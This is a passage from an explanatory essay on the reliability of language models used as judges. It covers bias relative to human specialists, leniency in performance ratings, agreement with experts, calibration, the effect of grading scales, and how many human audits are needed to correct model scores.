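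GPT-5.1 seemed to have the opposite bias, because it scored its own explanation 0.33 points below the other judges' average. It looked harsh because the other judges were generous; its score was only 0.01 points below the specialists'. Measuring each judge against its peers has the same weakness as severity adjustment. If all five judges had overrated an explanation by one point, each judge's bias would have been zero by Wang and colleagues' measure.

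The specialists could have been too strict. Wang and colleagues checked the models' risk levels against four years of transactions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which the specialists had rated highest, also matched the data best, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But GPT-5.1, which the specialists had rated a close second, matched the data less well than Gemini or Grok. Each correlation is based on only 15 kinds of business, so these differences may be due to chance. The check also compares only the order of the risks, so it can't show whether an explanation deserved an 8.2 or an 8.7.

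Model judges do better than people in some respects. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave GPT-5-mini objective but noisy results from online workers whom human raters had already assessed. The human raters had been lenient when their scores determined a worker's bonus, but the model was not, even when told about the bonus, and its ratings were much more accurate.

The advantage disappeared when the model had no objective results to work from. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the heads of S&P 500 companies and to give the lowest score to the worst fifth. It gave that score to 0.2%, about one person. When it rated five at a time and could compare them, the figure rose only to 0.8%. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to rate generously from human writing about performance, which tends to be positive. For a company, a model judge is therefore most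 useful for checking an answer against a guideline and least useful for giving an overall impression of character.

A model judge that agrees with human raters in general may not agree as well with experts. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 sets of human ratings. On graded scales, every model's scores correlated more closely with those of non-experts than with those of experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. They also warn that people and models may agree only because they share biases.

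Recalibration can make this worse or better depending on its target. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model judge after training to simultaneously limit its bias toward long answers, answers in a particular position and models from its own family. But the judge predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, so if people prefer the flattering answer, a perfectly calibrated judge will predict that they do. The company would have to calibrate its judge against reference answers to avoid the physicians' contamination.

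### Changing the grading scale

Li and colleagues tested whether a model judge gives equivalent scores when only the scale changes. Six models and 12 graduate students rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and all of them could use fractions. A rater with a settled opinion who gives an item 4 out of 5 should also give it 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100.

The average model score agreed best with the average human score on a scale of 0 to 5, at 0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement, followed by 0.840 on a scale of 0 to 100 and 0.805 on a scale of 0 to 10. These differences are modest, and the best scale varied with the task. For open-ended questions, it was 0 to 10.

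The kind of task made a bigger difference than the scale. When the models judged how similar two sentences were on a scale of 0 to 5, they agreed closely, and their average score had a reliability of 0.97. For open-ended answers, the reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the students. The students' average was more reliable partly because there were twice as many of them, but doubling the number of models would have raised the models' reliability only to about 0.77. Companies also need judges most for open-ended answers, because they have no answer key for them.

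Stureborg and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with experts better on a scale of 1 to 10 than on 1 to 5 or 1 to 100. The two studies may conflict because Stureborg and colleagues asked for whole numbers. With only five possible scores, many summaries tie, whereas a judge that can give 3.7 loses no detail on a short scale. A scale of 1 to 100 didn't add much detail either, because the models mostly gave scores between 70 and 100 and gave round numbers such as 90 and 95 far more often than 92.

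A company should therefore choose one scale, test it on its own material, and avoid comparing a score from that scale with a score converted from another. It can still use a model judge as a cheap source of ratings and correct the average with reference answers, because the correction works the same way for human and model ratings.

Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate and remove each judge's average error. The typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160, because the judges still disagreed with the human scores about which essays were good. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge at first wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, meaning that the human scores would have passed them. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

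Replacing the physicians also doesn't reduce the number of answers the company has to audit. If the gaps between a model's scores and the reference answers have a standard deviation of 1.0, auditing 100 answers per version leaves a standard error of about 0.14 in the difference between two versions, even if the model has scored a million others. The company has to repeat the audit whenever the judge changes. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of a judge would usually reveal four of the five changes in severity, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, would take about 100 essays.
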